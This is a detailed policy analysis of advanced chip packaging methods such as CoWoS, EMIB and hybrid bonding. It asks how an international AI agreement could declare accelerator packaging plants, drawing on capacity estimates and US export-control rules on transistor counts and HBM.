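# Which advanced chip packaging marks AI accelerators, and which is ordinary commercial production

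## Chip packaging and what a declaration would have to separate

Chip packaging is the last main stage of semiconductor manufacturing. A chip factory, or fab, prints many copies of a circuit onto a round silicon wafer, and packaging turns each copy into a part that a manufacturer can solder to a circuit board. For decades this was cheap, routine work. It became harder with advanced packaging, in which designers put several pieces of silicon very close together in one package.

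AI accelerators, the processors built mainly for training or running AI models in data centers, usually depend on advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium among current examples of accelerators. But phones, laptops, cameras and network switches also use related packaging methods. If states agreed to limit AI development by keeping count of accelerators, they might want each other to disclose the plants that package them. The agreement would then need wording that distinguishes those plants from the ones that serve consumer electronics.

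### One accelerator, from wafer to package

Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024 according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, is a useful example. It starts as part of a finished wafer at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all leading AI processors. A saw cuts the wafer into dies, each a single piece of patterned silicon. A lithography machine can expose at most 33 by 26 mm (858 mm²) at once, and this reticle limit caps the size of an ordinary die. Nvidia's dies have been close to the limit for years. *Advanced Packaging Part 2* (Patel, 2022), a survey for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, put the die of the older V100 at 815 mm².

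An accelerator's processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, which is a stack of memory dies. Copper connections called through-silicon vias run vertically through each die, and tiny solder bumps join one die to the next. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make these stacks and deliver them finished. A photograph in *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the think tank IAPS, shows six stacks around the H100's processor, though Nvidia enables only five in some versions.

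Flip chip is the basic way to attach a die. The packager forms solder bumps on the face of the die, turns it over, sets the bumps on matching metal pads and heats them in an oven until the solder melts and joins the die to the pads. The packager then cleans off the flux and fills the gap under the die with resin. In an ordinary product, the pads sit on a package substrate, a small board of organic laminate and copper whose wiring spreads the connections out to the much wider spacing of a circuit board.

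The H100 has an extra layer between its chips and the package substrate. This layer is a silicon interposer, a slice of silicon that carries fine wiring, and TSMC places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on top of it. Some of the wiring joins the processor to the memory. Through-silicon vias take power and the remaining signals down to larger solder bumps on the underside, which sit on the package substrate. The interposer has to lie under the processor and all the memory stacks, so it must be bigger than the reticle limit, and TSMC prints it in several exposures stitched together at the edges. The largest interposers of this type reach 3.3 times the limit, or about 2,700 mm², according to TSMC's product page, *CoWoS®*. Some other packages replace the silicon with redistribution layers, thin copper wiring in polymer that carries a die's connections to new positions.

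TSMC can do all of this itself, but much of the world's packaging happens elsewhere. Chip designers have traditionally sent finished wafers to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) company, which packages and tests chips made by others. *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding* (Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues, 2026) describes this older arrangement as a commodity service with little connection to the fab. That separation is breaking down because the finest methods need fab-like equipment and joint planning with the fab from the start. In 2022 Patel counted five companies that used flip chip for advanced packaging of logic chips in very high volume: the OSATs ASE and Amkor, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which also make wafers. A declaration that covered only OSATs, or only chipmakers, would therefore miss some of the companies that do advanced packaging.

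### Why the memory needs fine wiring

An accelerator can work only as fast as data reaches it. According to Silicon Almanac's online explainer *Chips on chips*, an ordinary DDR5 memory module on a circuit board has 64 data lines and delivers 51.2 gigabytes a second, while a memory stack built to the HBM4 standard has 2,048 lines and delivers up to 2,048 gigabytes a second. Nearly all of this fortyfold gain comes from having 32 times as many lines, since each HBM4 line is only a quarter faster than a line on the module.

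This many lines require very narrow wires. TSMC sells organic interposers with wires and gaps as narrow as 2 µm each, so 2,048 parallel lines fit into a strip about 8 mm wide (counting one layer and no shielding). If the wires and gaps were ten times wider, one stack would need a strip 8 cm wide, and six stacks would need half a meter. A circuit board's wires are too wide and too far apart for this, which is why the memory has moved into the package.

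Fine wires have high resistance, though, which limits how far they can usefully run. *PlaceIT* (2025), a study of how to arrange dies in a package, lists a reach of only 2 to 4 mm for links through a silicon bridge or a passive interposer. In the modeling in *CLIPGen* (2026), a coarse bump on an organic substrate uses about 63 femtojoules per bit and a fine one on a silicon interposer about 4.5, but at around 10 mm the resistance of the silicon wiring cancels the saving. Processor and memory therefore sit less than a tenth of a millimeter apart.

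Engineers compare ways of joining silicon by pitch, the distance from the center of one connection to the center of the next. Halving the pitch fits four times as many connections into the same area. *PlaceIT* gives a pitch of 150 to 200 µm for bumps on organic substrates. *CLIPGen* uses about 113 µm for organic substrates and 25 µm for silicon interposers, both figures from UCIe, an industry standard for links between dies. The Intel products in Patel's survey used micro-bumps, or smaller solder bumps, at 36 to 55 µm.

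Hybrid bonding joins two silicon surfaces directly, copper to copper and oxide to oxide, without solder. AMD's stacked cache memory used it at a 17 µm pitch in 2022. TSMC has reached 6 µm, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026). Woychik and colleagues present examples down to 1.6 µm and consider the method necessary at about 10 µm and below.

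| Method | Spacing between connections | Connections per mm², on a square grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flip chip | about 110 to 200 µm | 25 to 80 |
| Micro-bumps | about 25 to 55 µm | 330 to 1,600 |
| Hybrid bonding | 17 µm down to 1.6 µm | 3,500 to 390,000 |

An accelerator's link to its HBM usually belongs in the middle row. Hybrid bonding is far denser, but Sony, which makes camera sensors for phones, shipped the most hybrid-bonded chips in 2022. A rule based only on a maximum connection spacing would cover those sensors before it covered many accelerators.

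### The main families

Manufacturers sell these methods under many brand names, most of which fit into five families. The first three rows below are forms of 2.5D packaging, in which dies sit side by side and fine wiring beneath connects them.

| Family | How it joins the silicon | Trade names |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon interposer | One slice of silicon with fine wiring lies under all the dies. | TSMC CoWoS-S, Samsung I-Cube |
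| Organic interposer | Copper wiring in polymer does the same job with coarser lines. | TSMC CoWoS-R |
| Silicon bridge | Small pieces of silicon wiring lie only where two dies meet. | Intel EMIB, TSMC CoWoS-L and InFO-LSI, ASE FOEB |
| Fan-out | Molding compound surrounds the die, and wiring spreads beyond its edges. | TSMC InFO, ASE FoCoS, Samsung FOSiP |
| 3D stacking | Active dies lie on top of one another, with micro-bumps or hybrid bonds between them. | Intel Foveros, TSMC SoIC, Samsung X-Cube |

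These packaging families overlap. Patel describes advanced packaging as a continuum and matches CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L almost one to one with two versions of InFO. The main difference is that TSMC places the die first and builds the wiring around it for InFO, but builds the wiring first for CoWoS. One product can also combine several families. Intel's Ponte Vecchio processor combined 47 active dies using both EMIB and Foveros, and any accelerator with HBM contains 3D stacking, because the memory is a stack. A treaty that listed brand names would be easy to evade, since a company could rename its process or swap two steps and keep making much the same product.

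### What a declaration is

In arms control, a declaration is a formal inventory that a state gives to its treaty partners or to an inspectorate, listing what it has of a controlled item and often where. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues collect several precedents in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 listed their capital ships and tonnages. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their strategic arms under START I in 1991. States have declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

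Inspectors can use such a list to decide where to go. The list also makes concealment easier to punish. These treaties forbid certain activities outside declared sites, so an inspector who finds them at an undeclared plant doesn't have to prove what the owner intended. Both uses depend on a state being able to tell which of its plants belong on the list.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the advance toward superintelligence. The draft is exact about finished chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s must sit in a declared facility, and each state must register its clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The draft is much vaguer about chip production. Article VI provides for monitoring from the fabrication of logic chips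 and HBM through testing, packaging and assembly, including at facilities "producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware". It leaves the precise definitions of AI chip production facilities, AI chips and relevant hardware to an annex that has not been written.

The word "potentially" is hard to apply here. A line that puts phone chips into fan-out packages might be able to package accelerators after some months of work and with other tools, and the draft doesn't define how much conversion would count. The drafters acknowledge in their notes on the article that some processes serve both phone and AI chips, but they expect the AI chips to be easy to identify by their large HBM capacity and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. That may well be true of a finished chip that an inspector can examine, but it doesn't settle which buildings a state must list before any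 inspector arrives.

Under the draft, production of AI chips stops wherever tracking is not feasible, and any transfer of equipment for making them requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. If the annex's definition mistakenly covered an ordinary phone-chip line, its owner might have to wait for both governments to agree before buying a new packaging machine.

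### Two kinds of error, and a very large number of phones

A definition produces a false positive when it covers a non-AI product and a miss when it leaves out an AI accelerator. Both errors matter more than their percentages suggest, for different reasons.

There are far fewer AI accelerators than phones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, cites a worldwide total of 20.2 million accelerators from Epoch AI's data. This total is an estimate and has grown since. Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips mostly span a factor of about two, and its database covers only the five largest designers, but "tens of millions" is a safe description. For phones, *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026), from the market-research firm IDC, forecasts just over 1 billion shipments in 2026. That is down 16.7 percent because of a memory shortage,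 so the 2025 figure was at least 1.2 billion. Third-quarter shipments of 255.3 million, reported in IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), are consistent with a yearly total of about a billion.

Suppose a definition catches 99 percent of 20 million accelerators and wrongly catches 1 percent of a billion phones. It would then catch 19.8 million accelerators and 10 million phones, so about a third of the devices caught would be phones. If it wrongly caught 5 percent of phones, they would number 50 million and make up more than 70 percent of the total. Patel reported in 2022 that most smartphones contained fan-out packages. If that still holds, a rule covering all fan-out would catch more than 500 million phones a year, at least 25 for every accelerator. Even that ratio is an understatement, because it compares one year of phones with all the accelerators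 sold over several years.

These are counts of products, but a declaration lists plants. One plant can package many phone chips, so the imbalance between plants should be smaller than the imbalance between products. The product imbalance still affects inspectors' time, because if they have to search a declared plant's output for accelerators, nearly everything they see at a mixed or wrongly listed site will be something else.

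Missing 1 percent of 20 million accelerators would leave 200,000 uncounted. If each were as powerful as an H100, they would be enough for more than 11,000 clusters above the size that Scher and colleagues would require states to declare. Narrowing a definition to exclude phones is therefore risky if even a modest share of accelerators uses packaging that the narrower wording also excludes.

There are three main views on which packaging plants should be declared. One is to declare plants by process, meaning the packaging method they run, such as placing dies on silicon interposers. Another is to declare them by contents, meaning what their finished packages contain, such as a large processor together with HBM. The third is to leave packaging plants off the list and rely on the chip and memory fabs, where inspectors could count processor dies and HBM stacks before anyone packages them.

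## The case for declaring packaging lines

An accelerator's processor and memory usually come from different companies, often in different countries, and are first joined on the packaging line. Before then, inspectors can count only separate parts. Under the first of the three views, each state would declare which lines use a method such as TSMC's CoWoS and how much capacity they have, and inspectors would check the lines' output against that declaration.

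### Why start with packaging

Koopmanschap and Barten supply much of the argument, although they treat packaging as one step among several and don't propose a packaging declaration by itself. They want states to track every new AI chip from the fab through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. They consider this feasible because so few companies take part. TSMC dominates CoWoS, and they see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. They also point to the three makers of HBM and to ASML, the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. If tracking failed, states could halt production, which is realistic because they would only have to stop a handful of plants.

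The paper also points out that tracking new chips is more reliable than searching for hidden ones. Satellites can recognize the cooling equipment of a data center with 10,000 H100s, but one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Tracking chips at the source doesn't depend on the size of the cluster. If it works, states need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. However, the paper assesses only technical feasibility, not the commercial objections of companies that would have to reveal their customers' orders.

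In 2025 an inspector looking for accelerators would also have found them far more concentrated on a CoWoS line than in a chip fab. In the methodology for its dataset on chip components, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity that year for their accelerators, but only about 10 percent of its advanced logic capacity. A separate Epoch AI analysis, with slightly different timing assumptions, puts the shares at more than 90 percent and about 12 percent.

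That advantage is shrinking. *谁在抢CoWoS？* ("Who is grabbing CoWoS?"), a 2026 article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, quotes a UBS forecast that cloud AI products will account for 72 percent of demand for TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2027, up from 35 percent in 2026.

Packaging lines also take time to build. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, puts the wait for equipment at seven to nine months or more. If states updated their declarations every 90 days, as Scher and colleagues propose for computing clusters, inspectors who could see equipment orders would learn of a new line two or three updates before it began production.

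### Capacity and customers

TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts that packaging supply was tight enough to limit his customers' growth. The company said it would spend 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion on advanced packaging, testing, mask making and other items. It also said it was building 13 leading-edge and advanced packaging fabs in Taiwan and announced further packaging fabs in Arizona, but none of these statements included wafer numbers.

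Published capacity figures come from analysts, equipment makers and other suppliers, and they change quickly. Epoch AI's methodology uses 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026. By July, equipment makers cited in Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) said TSMC had originally planned 110,000 but would pass 130,000. For 2028, AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a newsletter item based on Taiwanese press coverage, reports a plan for 260,000.

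| Date | TSMC's CoWoS wafers per month | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | Analysts' benchmarks, collected by Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | Analysts' benchmarks, collected by Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 120,000 to 140,000 | Industry estimates in Wallstreetcn |
| End of 2027 | 170,000 to 200,000 | Industry estimates in Wallstreetcn |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Press report of a TSMC plan, in AsiaAI.FYI |

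Even the last two rows are uncertain, since Eastmoney also reports market hopes of 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of 2027, a year ahead of the plan in the newsletter. This uncertainty is an argument for declarations, because packaging capacity limits how many accelerators the world can make, and governments currently have to learn about it from market rumor.

Demand estimates are more detailed. According to Wallstreetcn, Morgan Stanley estimates from a supply chain survey that the main customers will need 1.384 million wafers in 2026 and 2.682 million in 2027. UBS's estimates are slightly lower, at 1.307 million and 2.475 million. The Morgan Stanley figures break down as follows.

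| Customer | 2026 (thousand wafers) | 2027 (thousand wafers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780 | about 1,220 |
| Broadcom | 300 | 484 |
| AMD, without Xilinx | 130 | 530 |
| Amazon's chips, through Annapurna and Alchip | 88 | 126 |
| MediaTek | 40 | 180 |
| Marvell | 17 | 64 |
| GUC | 14 | 60 |
| Xilinx, owned by AMD | 10 | 10 |
| Cisco | 5 | 6 |

Nvidia's share of CoWoS wafers falls from 56 percent to about 45 percent even as its orders grow. Inspectors could deal with nine customers, but they can't tell from a customer's name what is in the package. Broadcom's wafers go into network switches as well as Google's TPUs. AMD's server processors account for 50,000 of its wafers in 2026 and 270,000 in 2027, about half of its 2027 total. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports the same Morgan Stanley forecast and links the shift to demand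 for processors that support AI agents. A rule that covered every CoWoS line would count the switch chips and server processors along with the AI accelerators.

### From wafers to packages

Analysts already move between wafers and accelerators. Epoch AI's model starts with the number of chips that each company sold, which it infers mostly from revenue, adjusts it for inventory, and divides it by the number of packages that fit on a wafer and by the packaging yield. An inspectorate would run the same formula in reverse:

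packages = wafers × packages per wafer × yield

The forward version agrees fairly well with outside estimates. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and JP Morgan estimates 192,000. For AMD in 2025, Epoch AI's figure is 55,000 and JP Morgan's is 52,000. The gaps are wider for Google's TPUs. Epoch AI estimates 51,000 wafers in 2024 and 81,000 in 2025, while JP Morgan estimates 70,000 and 96,000 for Broadcom, which may include chips for other customers. JP Morgan hasn't published its method, so the two sets of estimates could share some inputs. Still, if the packages-per-wafer figures were badly wrong, a calculation from sales would be unlikely to come so close to estimates of packaging orders.

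A rough version of the reverse calculation needs only geometry. A 300 mm wafer covers about 70,700 mm². The reticle limit is 858 mm², so an interposer of 3.3 reticles covers about 2,830 mm² (slightly more than the 2,700 mm² on TSMC's product page), and one of 5.5 reticles covers about 4,720 mm². Wallstreetcn reports that TSMC began making the 5.5-reticle size in 2026. But Zhang's *台积电法说会* (2026), an account of TSMC's October results call, reports Wei's claim that five-reticle packages were in mass production.

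Dividing the wafer's area by the interposer's gives 25 small interposers or 15 large ones per wafer. Both numbers are much too high, because big rectangles fit badly into a circle. If the interposers are square and sit on a regular grid, and the outer 3 mm of the wafer is unusable (the margin Epoch AI assumes for logic wafers), only 16 small ones fit, in rows of three, five, five and three. Only nine large ones fit, in a three-by-three block whose corners come within about 1.5 mm of the unusable edge. These counts are 36 and 40 percent lower than simple division predicts.

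Yield matters much less. Chen (2026) reports yields above 98 percent in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, so a wafer loses less than one package on average.

| | 3.3 reticles | 5.5 reticles |
|---|---|---|
| Packages per wafer, by simple division | 25 | 15 |
| Packages per wafer, on a grid inside the edge | 16 | 9 |
| Working packages per wafer, at 98 percent yield | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| Packages from 1.384 million wafers (2026 demand) | 21.7 million | 12.2 million |
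| Packages from 2.682 million wafers (2027 demand) | 42.1 million | 23.7 million |

If every package were an accelerator of one of these sizes, Morgan Stanley's demand figures would correspond to 12 to 22 million packages in 2026 and 24 to 42 million in 2027. Production will be lower than demand. Suppliers quoted by Wallstreetcn estimate the current shortfall at about 20 percent, and one forecast puts it above 30 percent in 2027.

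The assumption about size is the weaker one, because the number of packages per wafer varies widely. Wallstreetcn links MediaTek's 180,000 wafers in 2027 mainly to 3.6 million Google TPUs, or 20 per wafer. It expects 6.75 million AMD server processors from 270,000 wafers, or 25 per wafer. Nvidia's Vera, also a server processor, needs somewhat more than 100,000 wafers for 5.75 million units, or more than 50 per wafer. A state that declared only that it had packaged 100,000 wafers could have produced fewer than 900,000 of the largest accelerators or more than 5 million server processors.

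A packaging line's output can also fall below its capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies it tracks used 99 percent of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 but only 83 to 86 percent in each later quarter, after TSMC had expanded and memory had become the tighter constraint. Some of the remaining capacity went to other companies, and some probably stood idle. An inspector who multiplied declared capacity by packages per wafer would have overestimated accelerator production in those quarters.

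States could fix both problems by declaring how many wafers each line actually processed and the interposer size of each product. The reverse calculation would then give a fairly precise number of packages. Declaring interposer size goes beyond declaring a process, though, because it also gives some information about what the product contains.

### How far production has spread

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on TSMC's dominance, which the packaging shortage is reducing. Wallstreetcn expects ASE and its subsidiary SPIL to have capacity for 30,000 CoWoS-type wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 50,000 a year later. Its figures for Amkor are 20,000 and 30,000. If TSMC has capacity for 130,000 at the end of 2026, ASE and Amkor would have about 28 percent of the three companies' total. They would have 29 to 32 percent at the end of 2027. AsiaAI.FYI names UMC, another Taiwanese chipmaker, as another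 alternative for Nvidia and the cloud companies.

Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S.* (2026) reports that TSMC will buy advanced packaging and testing services from Amkor for its customers in the United States. The agreement builds on a 2024 memorandum under which the companies planned to bring CoWoS and other packaging methods to Arizona. An accelerator sold as a TSMC product might therefore be packaged in a building that Amkor owns and runs. Inspectors could count it twice if both companies declared it, or miss it if each left the declaration to the other. The duty to declare should therefore fall on whoever operates the building, regardless of the process's brand name or who holds the customer's contract.

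Intel is a harder case for a count based on wafers. TrendForce's *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025) reported that some cloud companies were considering moving from CoWoS to EMIB because they needed larger packages. By 2026, according to Wallstreetcn, Intel had won an order for Google's next TPU with a version called EMIB-T, and Nvidia planned to use EMIB in its future Feynman GPU. Wei told analysts that he welcomed EMIB-T because it would take some of the load off TSMC and help TSMC sell more chip wafers.

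EMIB needs silicon only for its bridges, so it uses a third to a fifth as much as CoWoS, according to Wallstreetcn. A wafer of bridges would therefore serve several times as many packages as a wafer of interposers, and the conversion above would badly undercount Intel's output. A declaration that covered only CoWoS would miss accelerators packaged with EMIB.

The list of companies is still short. Outside China, most of the relevant capacity belongs to TSMC, ASE, Amkor and Intel, with Samsung as another possible supplier. TrendForce expected in September 2026 that CoWoS-L would remain the mainstream packaging for AI chips through 2028, according to a headline on the trade site I-Connect007. The argument for declarations depends more on there being few plants than on one company having a monopoly, and Koopmanschap and Barten still seem right that there are few. They seem less right that TSMC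 has no large alternative, and a text that named only TSMC's process would already be out of date.

China is the biggest gap in the evidence, because the capacity figures above include no Chinese line. Epoch AI doesn't track Huawei or Cambricon, two Chinese designers of accelerators, and its packaging figures describe TSMC's lines. Wallstreetcn names JCET, a Chinese OSAT, among the domestic companies trying to catch up, but gives no capacity for it. Indirect evidence suggests that Chinese capacity is substantial. Epoch AI's methodology cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung exported about 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just before American export controls took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so that month's imports could supply 1.75 million of those processors. Each would need a packaging line that can join a processor to HBM.

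Under an agreement led by the United States and China, governments could compare Taiwan's declaration of its packaging lines with several independent estimates of TSMC's capacity, customers and equipment orders. They would have far less to compare with China's declaration, so inspectors would have to rely more on visits and on records of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) deliveries.

### Listing advanced packaging as a class

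A broader version of this view would make states declare every advanced packaging line, whatever the method. The rule would cover CoWoS, EMIB and the OSATs' equivalents without relying on brand names, which has become more useful as the methods converge. According to TrendForce, TSMC is reportedly developing an approach similar to EMIB while continuing to expand CoWoS.

The broad version would also still work if packaging moved from round wafers to square panels. TrendForce (2026) expects TSMC to begin mass production on panels measuring 310 mm on each side in the second half of 2028. Each panel has 36 percent more area than a 300 mm wafer and wastes less of it at the edge. A panel would hold 16 square 5.5-reticle interposers, compared with nine on a wafer, or 25 square 3.3-reticle interposers, compared with 16 on a wafer. If a treaty set its reporting threshold in wafers per month, a plant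 could switch to panels and make more accelerators while processing fewer pieces. A threshold in square millimeters of finished package would avoid this problem.

The drawback of the broad version is how much ordinary production it would cover. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, cites supply-chain sources who say that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced process and packaging resources. Apple's share goes mostly to phones and computers. Patel observes that most smartphones contained fan-out packages, which suggests that a definition of the whole class would include many consumer products. The 87 percent figure that makes CoWoS attractive as a filter does not apply to advanced packaging in general.

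Taiwan's and South Korea's legal lists of protected technologies may be a poor model for negotiators' wording, because they are meant to stop technology from leaking abroad. A government that fears losing know-how has good reason to define a technology broadly, to include materials, equipment, designs and work still in the laboratory. An engineer who takes a process recipe to a foreign competitor does the same damage whether the recipe is for a phone chip or an accelerator, and whether the plant makes ten packages a month or ten million.

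Counting accelerators requires information that such wording can leave out. Inspectors need to know which building to visit, how much it produces, and when a line under construction counts as operating. If a protective list is too broad, a company may need permission to sell a machine or share a design, a nuisance that arises only when something is about to leave the country, whereas a declaration that is too broad would subject a phone-chip plant to regular reports and inspections for as long as it operated. A list meant to stop leaks could still help negotiators name the methods, but they would have to add a minimum output, a unit of measurement and a rule about who reports a shared site.

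## The case for declaring by what the package contains

Declaring plants by what their finished packages contain would leave out CoWoS lines that make only switch chips or server processors, and would cover plants that package accelerators with EMIB. If the test were a large processor with HBM beside it, negotiators would have to set a minimum processor size, define HBM, and find someone who could confirm that a package met both criteria.

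The US Commerce Department has already tried this for export licensing. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of advanced chips to China and elsewhere, issued a rule called *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule sets out when foundries (fabs that make other companies' designs) and OSATs are to treat a chip as an AI chip. It took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31. It governs shipments and doesn't list plants, but it is much more detailed than the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues.

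### How an AI chip can look harmless at the fab

American export rules define an AI chip by its performance. The measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. Datasheets usually count each step as two operations, so a chip advertised at 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is the main threshold in 3A090.a, the control list's entry for AI chips. The entry also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimeter of advanced logic die.

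A fab can't determine this number from a wafer. It knows which process it ran and how big the die is, but it depends on the customer to say what the chip can do. In October 2023 the bureau therefore gave fabs a warning sign, Red Flag 19. If a product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, it probably needed a license, and the fab had to investigate before shipping it. A fab that couldn't resolve its doubts was supposed to ask the bureau for advice or apply for a license.

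By January 2025 the bureau had found two gaps in this test. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still reach the performance threshold. A customer could also order a die just below that limit and hire an OSAT to build it into something more powerful. Two dies of 40 billion transistors each would pass the test at the fab, but an OSAT could then combine them with HBM in one package to make an 80-billion-transistor accelerator. The bureau called this risk "not hypothetical", citing persistent attempts to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

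### What the rule presumes, and how a company can rebut it

The rule reverses the burden of proof. When a fab or an OSAT wants to ship a logic chip made on a 16/14 nm process or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors (the three-dimensional kind in modern processors), it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data center. This covers a vast number of ordinary chips, including modern phone processors. The presumption binds only fabs and OSATs, and mostly affects shipments from a fab to a chip designer or an OSAT. A company can overcome it in any of three ways:

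- The chip's designer vouches for its performance. The designer must be on the bureau's approved list or count as "authorized", and it must supply a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip falls below the performance thresholds.
- The fab packages the die itself and attests to the contents of the finished package. It must do so outside Macau and the countries under US arms embargoes, which include China.
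- An OSAT on the bureau's approved list packages the die and makes the same attestation.

The first approved list named 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Authorized designers are companies from Taiwan or from certain countries that cooperate on export controls. They must agree to give the fab information about themselves. Every quarter, the fab sends the bureau this information and the quantity of each controlled chip it has sold them. The list of OSATs named 24 companies, including the chipmakers TSMC, Samsung and Intel as well as ASE and Amkor.

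A fab or OSAT attests to the number of transistors in the finished package, and from 2027 it also matters whether the package contains HBM. The package must stay within the limits in Note 1 to 3A090.a, as reprinted in a correction the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in February 2025.

| Year in which the export is completed | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
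| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | no separate limit, so 30 billion if read literally |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

HBM therefore makes no difference to the limit until January 2027. The gap in 2028 looks like a drafting slip, since there is no obvious reason to raise a limit, lower it for a year and raise it again. More seriously, the preamble says that companies must presume a chip is controlled when its package exceeds the limit, but paragraph d of the note says "below". The February correction fixed a line in the table of license requirements but reprinted paragraph d with the mistake. A regulator can clear up such an error with a phone call when the parties are friendly, but under a treaty, a state that wanted to avoid declaring a plant could rely on the literal text.

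The higher limits presumably allow for growth in ordinary chips, but the increase from 30 to 40 billion between 2025 and 2029 is only about 7.5 percent a year. If consumer processors grow faster than that, more of them will exceed the limit every year.

### Counting transistors

The bureau wanted measures that someone other than the designer could check. A fab's contract might forbid it to analyze the customer's design file, and even with the file, it might struggle to work out the chip's performance. But a fab knows immediately which process it used. The bureau also considered the transistor count verifiable, because the fab knows the dies, the OSAT knows how many go into a package, and the two can communicate.

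Nobody has to count anything under a microscope. The rule takes the number of transistors that a process can fit into a square millimeter and multiplies it by the area of the die. It then adds up the results for every advanced logic die in the package:

package count = sum over advanced logic dies of (process density × die area)

Suppose a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimeter. A 250 mm² die then counts as 25 billion transistors, which is below the 30 billion threshold. Two of these dies in one package count as 50 billion and exceed it, even if an OSAT bought them in separate orders. A single die at the reticle limit of 858 mm² would count as almost 86 billion. It would stay below the threshold only on a process with fewer than 35 million transistors per square millimeter.

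This method overestimates the number of transistors, because real designs don't fill every square millimeter as densely as the process allows. The bureau accepts the overestimate because a chip that passes on the high estimate also passes on the true number. For close cases, a fab or OSAT may instead use standard design software to estimate the number from the design file.

The sum leaves out memory dies and any logic made on older, planar processes, so an accelerator assembled entirely from 28 nm planar dies would count as zero. Such an accelerator would need far more silicon and power for the same work, so the gap is small for now, but a treaty meant to last for decades might have to close it.

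The table below compares the rule with the earlier warning sign.

| | Red Flag 19, October 2023 | Rule of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | The customer's description is acceptable unless something looks wrong. | Every advanced logic chip is an AI chip for a data center. |
| Transistor line | more than 50 billion | 30 billion or more |
| Role of HBM | The flag requires it. | It lowers the limit from 2027. |
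| What the company must do | Investigate, then ask the bureau if doubts remain. | Rebut the presumption or meet the license requirements for AI chips. |
| Whose word counts | the customer's, after questions | an approved or authorized designer's, the packaging fab's or an approved OSAT's |

The bureau still relies partly on claimed performance. An approved designer can clear a chip with only a datasheet, however many transistors the chip has. In practice, the 30-billion-transistor threshold applies to customers whose performance claims the bureau doesn't accept.

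### Defining HBM

Any definition that mentions HBM has to say what it is, and the industry standard is an unreliable guide because a manufacturer could depart from it slightly and claim to be making something else. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule of December 2024, uses bandwidth per area instead:

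memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack or package (mm²)

Memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter needs a license for China, whether or not it follows the HBM standard. All HBM stacks in production at the time exceeded this threshold. The bureau chose bandwidth density over total bandwidth so that chip designers couldn't avoid the requirement by using more, smaller stacks.

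Some examples show how the formula behaves. The areas in this table are assumptions.

| Item | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Above 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HBM4 stack | 2,048 | 100 | 20.5 | yes |
| A stack half the size with half the bandwidth | 1,024 | 50 | 20.5 | yes |
| A DDR5 memory module | 51.2 | 4,000 | 0.01 | no |
| One HBM4 stack alone in a package 33 mm square | 2,048 | 1,089 | 1.9 | no |
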